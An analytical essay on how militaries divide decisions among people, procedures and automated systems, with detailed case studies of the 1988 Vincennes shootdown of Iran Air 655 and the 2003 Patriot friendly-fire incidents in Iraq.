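# What Militaries Gain and Lose When Machines Take Over Parts of Human Decisions

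## How military work is divided among people, procedures and machines

Armed forces have used highly automated defensive weapons for most of a century. A radar finds an aircraft that no lookout could see, a computer predicts its path, and software may recommend a weapon or launch one. People and written orders also play a part at every step. How a force divides the work among people, procedures and machines affects how fast it can act, which mistakes it tends to make, and who can account for them afterwards.

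### One task, three arrangements

One example is deciding whether an aircraft on a radar screen is friendly. The radar shows a track, a moving point with a position, speed and course. In the oldest arrangement, a crew follows a written procedure. Operators note the aircraft's position and speed, look for the electronic signals it gives off, and use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer with a code. Then they label the track friend, unknown or hostile.

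People build a good deal of judgement into written procedures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 United States Navy training manual, which warned that an aircraft might fail to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query only because of faulty equipment. The manual advised crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact, and to assume it was an enemy if time ran short. Once a crew has decided what a contact is, the crew still needs permission to shoot, which comes from the rules of engagement, the orders that say when and against whom a unit may use force.

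Software can also do the labelling. It compares the track's position, speed, IFF reply and emissions with stored criteria and proposes the label "hostile", and the crew decides whether to fire. This software is a decision-support system, which sorts information or recommends an action that a person may accept or reject. The human is in the loop, meaning that the machine cannot act until a person approves. With one more change of setting, the machine fires at any track that meets the criteria unless somebody halts it. The human is then on the loop, watching the machine act by itself and able to stop it.

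All of these settings exist on equipment now in service. Kahn and colleagues compared Aegis, the air-defence system on American warships, with Patriot, the Army's ground-based missile system, and found nearly the same range of modes on both. "In the loop" and "on the loop" describe what the equipment permits, not how much thinking the person does. An operator who has seconds to approve and only the machine's label to go by is in the loop but may add very little.

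When software supplies the label, the crew's work also changes from building an identification out of several clues to comparing a finished answer with whatever clues they still look at. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, such as firing at an airliner because the software labelled it hostile, and errors of omission, such as missing an attacker because no alert sounded. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Experimenters have tried to measure how often military personnel make either mistake. Telling crews to distrust the machine is a poor remedy for automation bias, because a crew that distrusts every label also rejects the correct ones.

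How much crews rely on the machine depends partly on what their service expects. Kahn and colleagues report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track and let them do so by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. Organisational norms like these are what a unit expects of its members in practice, whether they learn it from doctrine or from colleagues. The comparison shows that norms can differ widely around similar equipment, but not which norm is safer, since both services have had lethal accidents.

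### The sociotechnical view, from the coal face

A sociotechnical system consists of people, procedures and machines that do a job together, so changing one changes the work of the others. The idea came out of British coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of how mechanisation had changed work underground. Small teams had once dug short stretches of coal and carried out every task themselves. The mechanised "longwall" method spread the men along a much longer face and split the job over three shifts, so nobody saw the whole job. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast on the article, efficiency rose, but so did infighting, blame and resistance, and the mines added layers of management because managers could no longer observe the whole operation.

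A team can still work well after its job is mechanised. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled what Bamforth saw on a visit to his old pit in South Yorkshire. Miners in a new seam there had worked out their own arrangement, with their union's backing. They used modern equipment, but groups swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves, as miners had done before mechanisation. Trist found low absence, few accidents and high output, while the conventional parts of the same pit had all the industry's usual troubles. Engineers had assumed that a technology dictates the organisation around it, but Trist called what these miners had done an organisational choice.

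In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two longwall coal faces in the same seam with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each paid for its own task. On the other, 41 men shared all the tasks and a single pay sheet. Cutters on the conventional face, whose pay depended on yards cut, left coal behind for the next men to dig out, and about a quarter of all time at that face went on jobs that one group had created for another. The men there missed 20.0 per cent of possible shifts, against 8.2 per cent on the shared face. By the end of the filling shift, work had fallen behind schedule in 69 per cent of cycles on the conventional face and 5 per cent on the shared face.

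Output was 67 per cent of the face's estimated potential under the conventional arrangement and 95 per cent under the shared one, though these figures do not allow for the poorer haulage on the conventional face. More seriously, the shared face had a different pay scheme as well as a different division of labour, and a comparison of two faces cannot separate the effects. It does show that identical cutting equipment can be used in two very different working systems. A mine produces coal every day, so a bad arrangement soon shows up in the tonnage, whereas an air-defence missile crew may go for years without a real engagement that could reveal one.

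### Four stages a machine can take over

Whether a system is "automated" is too broad a question, because designers can decide how much to give the machine at each stage of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The paper starts from the premise that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

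Aegis fits the scheme well because its crews can switch on separate automatic functions, which the Navy calls doctrines. One gathers information by sending IFF queries to every aircraft in a chosen area. Another does analysis by giving each track an identity. A third takes over part of the choice by picking out threatening targets and notifying the crew to engage them manually. In the most automatic setting, the system also acts, launching missiles unless a person intervenes.

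Another function in Kahn and colleagues' comparison removes tracks from the operator's display if they match criteria for false returns, such as those caused by weather. Most of the time this is presumably routine. But if the filter removes a real aircraft, requiring human approval before firing cannot help, because the operator never sees the track.

Software that sifts information can settle much of a decision, even when a person makes the final choice. This complicates the common design advice to let the machine do the sifting and leave the decision to a person. In a paper on controlling groups of robotic vehicles, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo proposed a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, and treated decision-making as a separate matter. In a targeting cell, the staff that finds, checks and passes on targets for a commander's approval, software might search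 the images and rank the candidates. The commander may still approve every strike, but the ranking has already determined which candidates the commander sees and in what order.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known case against careless automation is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. The designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators, who tend to get the rare and difficult cases and the duty of watching the machine.

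Automation itself makes both jobs harder. Manual skill decays without use, so a former expert who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge fades in the same way, and people acquire it by acting and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that those who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. And since operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, the task demands more skill than usual.

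People also struggle to monitor machines. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge observed that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Her deepest objection was that people cannot verify a computer's decisions as it makes them. An organisation installs the computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, so the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She called this an impossible task. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see on what basis it should overrule the machine.

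Transparency is how much users, commanders and investigators can see of a system's state, its data and the steps that led to a decision. Interpretability is how well a person can understand why a system gave a particular output. A crew might see every reading behind a "hostile" label on a radar console and still be unable to work out why those readings produced it. Bainbridge proposed that, where a person must monitor the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Engineers have since developed a different remedy, techniques for explaining outputs after the fact.

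Her paper presents an argument more than new measurements. Its point about vigilance rests on experiments and its point about manual skill on studies of process operators, while other parts rest on reasoning and examples from industry. She thought the problems could be managed. Operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. Her final irony was that the automated systems that work best, and so rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training.

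### What a force trades when it automates

The most obvious trade is between speed and checking. An incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision, and Army guidance gave that reason for running Patriot automatically. But in the seconds the machine saves, somebody might have noticed that the track was wrong. A force can use the time it gains at one stage to check more carefully at another or to handle more targets, and the equipment doesn't determine which.

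Automation also lets a smaller staff do the same work, but fewer people then check each decision independently. Suppose that a reviewer misses one wrong identification in ten. Two reviewers with separate sources of information will both miss it one time in a hundred. If both rely on the same machine label, they tend to miss the same errors. When each misses with probability *p* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the chance that both miss is *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.5, that is 5.5 per cent, more than five times the figure for independent reviewers. A unit can therefore lose most of the benefit of a second reviewer even if it keeps both people, and it loses hardly anything by cutting a post that only repeated what the screen showed.

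Dividing work between people and machines also involves a trade-off between consistency and adaptation. Software applies the same criteria to every track, which a tired crew will not do, but those criteria reflect the situations its designers had in mind. Airbus and Boeing have taken opposite approaches to this trade-off. Kahn and colleagues describe how Airbus builds in hard limits that stop pilots from taking the aircraft outside its safe range, while Boeing's limits warn pilots, who can override them. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, and both have had crashes with heavy loss of life. Military users face an extra difficulty that airlines do not, because an opponent has a strong incentive to look for situations the criteria fail to cover.

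A force that delegates a task may lose the skill to do it. Air France Flight 447 is the usual civilian example. In 2009, over the Atlantic, ice on parts of the aircraft caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew's responses put the aircraft into a stall from which it did not recover. Some analysts concluded that protective automation had weakened pilots' ability to fly without it. The cockpit also produced many confusing warnings, so lost skill can be only part of the explanation. Maintaining a skill takes money and time even in years when nobody needs it, so the training is easy to cut.

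### Three explanations of accidents

Scholars disagree about where to look for the cause when such a system kills the wrong people. In *Machine Failing*, a study of American military software, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) sets out two established theories and adds his own.

Normal accidents theory attributes accidents to the structure of the technology. Some systems are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Tight coupling requires central control because small mishaps escalate quickly, but complexity requires people on the spot who understand the equipment and can act on their own judgement. An organisation cannot fully meet both requirements, so the theory's adherents conclude that accidents in these systems are unavoidable. Ding cites a false alert in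 1979, when American missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Someone had inserted data from a training tape just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station, a coincidence that hardly anyone could have predicted. The theory is less useful for explaining why one complex system fails while a similar one runs for decades.

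Scholars of high-reliability organisations base their case on the long and excellent safety records of the United States Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, which use hazardous and interdependent technology. They argue that good norms prevent failure. Members defer to whoever has the expertise, the organisation studies its own mistakes, and authority can move between the centre and the front line as the situation requires. Experienced operators may even bypass a procedure to keep the system safe. These scholars see an accident as evidence of poor training or a weak safety culture. Ding objects that many of the military operations behind the theory took place outside combat, where safety did not have to compete with other goals. In combat it does, because a crew that holds its fire to be safe may lose its ship.

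Ding traces the failure to years earlier, when officials and contractors specify the software without the people who will use it. American military software has mostly followed a "waterfall" sequence, in which developers settle the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver. Operators give their views near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding identifies three consequences: displays that are hard to use, weaknesses that nobody discovers because developers do not know how crews will use the system, and known faults that go uncorrected. His clearest example is the Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the last days of the Gulf War. A timing error in Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews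 would run the system for long periods without restarting it.

Ding concludes that a better Army culture could not have prevented the deaths at Dhahran. That seems too strong. Regular restarts of the computers would have been a purely organisational remedy, and an organisation that listened to its technical specialists might have ordered them. He concedes that the conditions for all three explanations are often present in the same accident, and he looks for evidence that would favour one over another. A fault that specialists knew about but nobody repaired points to the way the military buys software. A combination of events that no one had seen before supports normal accidents theory, and a small error that grew because operators could not manage a sound system supports the high-reliability school. Ding examines three accidents and also one success, to see whether early contact with users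 helps. All four cases are American, and official inquiries are an uneven source for them. Military operators usually staff the boards of inquiry, and Ding notes that they tend not to examine the design process because they do not want to implicate senior procurement officials.

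## The cruiser Vincennes, 1988: a crew misread its own system's data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in Iran, to Dubai. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them, while Aegis, the ship's air-defence system, was tracking an aircraft in a steady climb. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty completed within a month. Aegis had recorded its tracks on tape, so his team could compare the system's data at each moment with what the crew remembered.

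### What Aegis did and what it left to the crew

Sailors fought the ship from the combat information centre, a room of consoles and large screens. Most of their information came from Aegis. Its radar found aircraft, and its software followed each one as a numbered track, attached IFF replies to it, and exchanged tracks with other ships over a data link. Aegis crews can also let the software label tracks or fire at them, but that morning the crew did both.

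To see a track's details, an operator selected, or "hooked", it and read the figures from a small text display on the console. The captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers mainly watched four large screens that showed tracks as symbols on a map. A symbol could carry a label and indicate course and speed, but the large screens could not show altitude in real time. To get a track's altitude, an officer had to hook the track or rely on somebody who had.

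Rogers did not normally use his own text display and relied on his operators, who he thought were better trained to read theirs. Before reaching the Gulf, he had also moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him to coordinate air defence for the whole force. That officer also had to report on the air and surface battles by radio, and a less experienced officer took over the ship's own air-warfare post. Fogarty concluded that the change left the less experienced officer acting largely as a console operator and made it harder for the senior officer to assess the aircraft independently. The internal voice circuit, which carried most of the spoken reports, was so busy that people struggled to get information across.

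### From take-off to firing

The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off at 0647 GMT, 27 minutes late. Civil and military aircraft shared the airfield it left from, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. American commanders had also warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. During the battle, one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and the turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks.

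The following times and figures come from the U.S. Department of Defense report. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Aegis data on the airliner | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 miles away, first detection | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
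| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The senior air-warfare officer proposes to fire at 20 miles; another officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 0652 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire |
| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, then 14 miles, 12,000 feet | An operator begins to report falling altitude late in this minute |
| 0654 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
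| 0654 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missile hits |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the ship had picked up no radar emissions that would confirm it was a fighter. The crew repeatedly broadcast warnings on military and civil distress frequencies. Fogarty thought that the airline pilot, busy with the climb and air traffic control, was probably not listening, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The officer who suggested it was a commercial aircraft had noticed its altitude slowly rising, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

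When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, an operator, the tactical information coordinator, reported that it was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire.

### How the track became an F-14

The airliner was sending IFF code 6760 in Mode III, the mode that civil aircraft use. The identification supervisor could also query it with a device that accepted replies only from a chosen area, called the "range gate". When he selected the airliner's track over Bandar Abbas, he set the gate around the airfield. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so an operator had to move it by hand. The supervisor left it in place for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew out to sea.

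Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query. Fogarty considered this the likely source of the fighter code, although he could not identify the aircraft. The code was Mode II, 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the symbol on the large screen. The Aegis track file, which linked each IFF reply to a particular aircraft, contained no Mode II reply from the airliner.

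Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, and they present the shootdown as a harm caused by bias against automation. The U.S. Department of Defense report does not support their claim about identification. An operator entered the first label, "unknown, assumed enemy". The radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size, and Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. Code 6760 was consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one, since Iranian military aircraft had used civil codes and at times followed civil air routes. Aegis supplied correct data on altitude, course, speed and IFF, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was.

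The Vincennes crew had to interpret figures from their system, and the officers who acted on those figures mostly heard them from other people. The system did not label the aircraft as civilian, so the decision to fire was not a case of algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice.

### How a climb became a dive

The Aegis displays did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In *Machine Failing*, Ding tells the story of Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s at RCA, its main contractor. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of the same kind, and he wanted the display to include the rate of change of altitude. He recalls screaming at his boss over it, but he lost the argument. Operators therefore had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or with a scratch pad or calculator.

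An aircraft's rate of climb is its change in altitude divided by the time elapsed. Aegis tracked the airliner at 11,230 feet when it was 16 miles away and at 12,370 feet when it was 12 miles away. At about 380 knots, it covered those four miles in a little under 40 seconds, so it was climbing at roughly 1,800 feet a minute. The calculation is simple, but the operator had to remember the earlier altitude and its time while following a gun battle and listening to a crowded voice circuit.

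An operator could also confuse range with altitude, since both appeared as numbers on the same text display. As an aircraft approaches, its range falls even if its altitude is rising. Fogarty thought it entirely possible that the tactical information coordinator had read out only the range and others had taken it for altitude, or that he had mixed up the two figures himself. The details of the false report fit this explanation well. General George Crist, head of United States Central Command, noted that the coordinator described a fall of 1,000 feet per mile. Anyone who mistook a range in miles for an altitude in thousands of feet would see that rate of descent. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, although Aegis data put it almost 3,000 feet higher.

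The crew's memories are weak evidence of what they saw before the launch. Several remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet at or near the time of firing, and one told the inquiry that he could not get the figure out of his mind. The tapes show that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell. The ship nevertheless reported 7,800 feet and descending, and the error reached Washington. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* that Crowe at first said publicly that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside its air corridor. The recordings showed that he was wrong on both points. Without them, the crew's sincere testimony might have become the official account.

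### Track number 4474

Another explanation for the reported descent is that someone read accurate data about the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, while the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking it as 4131. *Machine Failing* describes a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway in which Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 for the airliner and gave 4474 to an American naval aircraft that was coming in to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Aegis did not alert the crew to the change. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have received details of the naval aircraft, which was descending.

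The Navy's own historians accept this account. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asks for an update on 4474 and hears that it is descending at 450 knots. Fogarty had concluded that no tracks were mixed up, on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out the reuse of 4474. His own timeline supports the reuse. At 0652 an operator selected 4474 and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, when the airliner was about 20 miles off and flying at some 360 knots.

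It is harder to show that the change of track number caused the false report. The number 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after that operator hooked it, no later than about 0653:45, and the tactical information coordinator's reports of falling altitude came after that. Two other operators remembered a descent at around 20 miles, which fits the theory better. The crew also reported a speed of 445 knots, close to that of the naval aircraft, but they gave it together with the altitude of 7,800 feet, so the figure may date from after the missile hit. Investigators could not recover the console actions of Rogers and his two most senior officers in the room, so they could not check which track any of them had selected. The number probably did change, but its effect on the decision remains a hypothesis, which the Navy's history states more firmly than the evidence allows.

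The unannounced change was a design fault, whatever its effect. The number people use to look up an aircraft should keep referring to that aircraft, or the system should warn them when it no longer does.

### Stress, displays and the design process

Fogarty noticed early that the crew's memories did not match the tapes, and he asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. Their main idea was "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced that a certain event is under way may unconsciously distort new information to fit it. On their account, the tactical information coordinator became certain the aircraft was an F-14 once he heard about the military code, and then made the evidence fit that belief. He also thought the officer in the ship's air-warfare post was weak, so he took the lead himself, and was reportedly yelling by the end.

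Expectation and stress can explain why so few people questioned the F-14 label, but they explain the timing of the altitude error less well. The coordinator had heard of the fighter at about 0650, yet the altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, more than three minutes later. If expectation alone was distorting his perception, the earlier readings should have been wrong too. He was already sure of the threat and was now calling out ranges as fast as he could. Confusing range with altitude at that point would explain more of the evidence.

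Later researchers have put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. The psychologist Richard Pew told a congressional hearing that designers decide what to automate while defining a system's basic architecture, and that they needed better ways to consider human performance at that stage. In *Machine Failing*, Ding traces the problem to the development of Aegis, for which RCA had won the main contract in 1969. The software standard at the time limited how far designers and users could revise the initial specifications together. Jaffe, who had lost the argument, recalled decades later that RCA drew up a requirements document and sent it to the Navy, whose representatives came back for one meeting of a few hours.

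The General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, provides stronger support. Its staff had finished their interviews about Aegis testing before the shootdown. They found that RCA's test site was on land and could not fire missiles, and that the version tested there differed from the one at sea. Crews in the tests could often guess when a threat would appear and from which direction. Such tests were unlikely to expose a display that people would misread in a confused fight near a civil airport. Fogarty's report covers the captain and crew at length but never mentions RCA.

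The design process had left the display without a climb indicator, but Crist observed that the senior air-warfare officer could have seen the altitude increasing with a quick glance at the text display directly in front of him. The officer testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew and considered reliable. Relying on trusted colleagues was an organisational norm, and usually a sensible one, since nobody can recheck every figure in a battle. It failed because the officer who was supposed to filter the reports passed them on unchecked. A large upward arrow beside the symbol would have made the mistake much harder to sustain, as would a rule that a senior officer must confirm any reported change in altitude before the captain acts on it.

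The reviewing officers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and because the track would have remained an assumed enemy even without the F-14 label. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Fogarty's view seems the best supported, because Rogers had already held his fire once when he lacked confirmation, and Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs of peaceful intent.

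### Human approval without independent sight

People approved every stage of the engagement. An operator labelled the track, the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, agreed to the shot, another operator pressed the button that authorised firing, and Rogers turned the key. Less was aboard another ship without a usable real-time data link, so he could not check the reports from the Vincennes. The U.S. Department of Defense report lists his confidence in Aegis among his reasons for agreeing.

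David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, judged the aircraft to be civilian because his own radar showed it climbing gradually and his ship had detected no fighter radar. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with Aegis, had a better picture. Both men trusted the Vincennes because of Aegis's reputation, but the ship was sending out its crew's mistaken reading of the system. Aegis let a ship follow more aircraft at longer range, but its reputation also led Carlson to withhold a useful second opinion.

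Keeping the decision with people therefore did little to protect the airliner, because those who approved the shot either could not see the data or did not look at it. Automatic firing would not necessarily have been safer, because software might have fired on a silent, approaching aircraft labeled "assumed enemy" at 20 miles, where Rogers chose to wait.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens. Crowe added that it should look at plainly displaying "ascending" or "descending", much as Jaffe had wanted more than a decade earlier. Fogarty also asked the Navy to find a way to make the IFF gate follow the hooked track, and suggested that crews practise with target drones flying like airliners among the simulated attackers.

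## The Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003: crews accepted wrong identifications

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery he or she mistook for an enemy one. Patriot's software produced false identifications and crews acted on them, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misread accurate data.

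The system also did the job the Army had sent it to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board published only a short summary of its classified report, so much of the evidence behind its praise and criticism remains secret.

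### How Patriot labels a track and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where the crew watches the tracks. Several batteries answer to a battalion, which has its own control post. The crew can identify tracks by hand or let the software do it.

The software can label an object an "anti-radiation missile", a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal and so threatens the crew directly. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003, but a battery could fire in self-defence at anything it had identified as an anti-radiation missile.

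A separate setting controls firing. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and the operator is in the loop, authorising each shot. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, supervising the software and able to stop it from firing. In either mode, the software may have identified the target.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recounts the history of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). One of the main contractor's engineers told him that the logic came from Safeguard, a US system built to intercept missiles at the edge of space in the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where there is more traffic and objects are easier to confuse. Its automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. Hawley calls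 the software brittle, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to control step by step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but Patriot shot none down. The Army came out of the war very confident in the automatic mode, and by 2002 its guidance made automatic engagement the default.

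### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. At 0248 local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. An IFF query got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, just after it began its descent, killing its two-man crew instantly.

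The Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement. The inquiry found that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled. It also faulted the criteria the software used to identify anti-radiation missiles, which covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The crew's training also concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on false alarms.

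A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the wrong identification and the shot. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder was not, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The airmen did not know about the fault, so they had no reason to follow the procedures for returning without IFF.

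The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. It did not have the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. Those codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, but the inquiry thought a fuller view of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

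According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed, because its flight path was changing. A crew in the habit of waiting might therefore have spared the aircraft without needing extra information, but the same habit could have gotten the crew killed if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

### The F-16

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at it. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Nobody was hurt. The missile probably hit a radar rather than destroying the whole battery. *Machine Failing* says the pilot destroyed the battery, but its notes quote another pilot who spoke of the loss of one radar, and Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* also reports a strike on a radar.

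This incident is evidence of how little the various forces knew about each other. It is not evidence that crews trusted their software too much, because no Patriot crew fired or approved a shot. The pilot quoted in *Machine Failing* complained that Patriot radars regularly locked on to friendly aircraft and that pilots had no idea where the batteries were. According to the Ministry of Defence, the planners who wrote the return procedures for Ali Al Salem had not allowed for the batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire.

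The Defense Science Board treated this as a general problem. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's airborne radar aircraft did not have the links or software to routinely share and match their tracks, although people tended to assume they were doing so, and a battery could be "very much alone".

### The F/A-18 and the false track

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted each target checked again before launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, which let the software stay in automatic mode but kept it from firing. About a week after the F-16 incident, Hawley writes, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's control post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only that they should prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher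 fired.

The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that carries its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. The seeker found no ballistic missile and instead found a Navy F/A-18 that was in the area. The missile killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft.

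Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* describes a more specific mechanism, in which the pulses of Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce a "ghost track", the trajectory of a ballistic missile that did not exist. One of its sources is a 2004 paper by Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called his explanation an informed guess in the paper's title. The public evidence for interference as the cause is stronger than the evidence for this mechanism.

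Hawley (2007) had written in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. His later version has different implications. If the track did not belong to any aircraft, an IFF query could not have cleared it, because there was no aircraft to respond. Someone would have had to doubt that the missile existed, which is harder than doubting its classification.

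The standby rule was meant to put a person between the software and the launch. It did, but with the batteries in automatic mode, an order to prepare to fire also caused them to fire. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in this mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, and his criticism seems fair, at least without public evidence of what the director could see in those seconds.

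### What "three of 12 engagements" counts

Patriot crews shot at friendly aircraft in two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18 per cent, according to Hawley's 2007 count. The other nine were against ballistic missiles. Accounts of these events often say that friendly fire made up a quarter of Patriot's engagements in the war. *Machine Failing* gives this figure, three incidents out of 12 engagements, and takes it from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. The twelfth engagement appears to be the F-16 incident, in which only the aircraft fired. That was a friendly-fire incident involving Patriot, but no Patriot crew shot at the wrong target in it.

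Both percentages make the software seem less accurate than it was. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500. The share of bad shots was high because real targets were scarce, with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. With only nine real targets, keeping friendly aircraft to no more than 1 per cent of all shots would have required an average of no more than 0.09 mistaken shots over the campaign, or about one in 450,000 flights.

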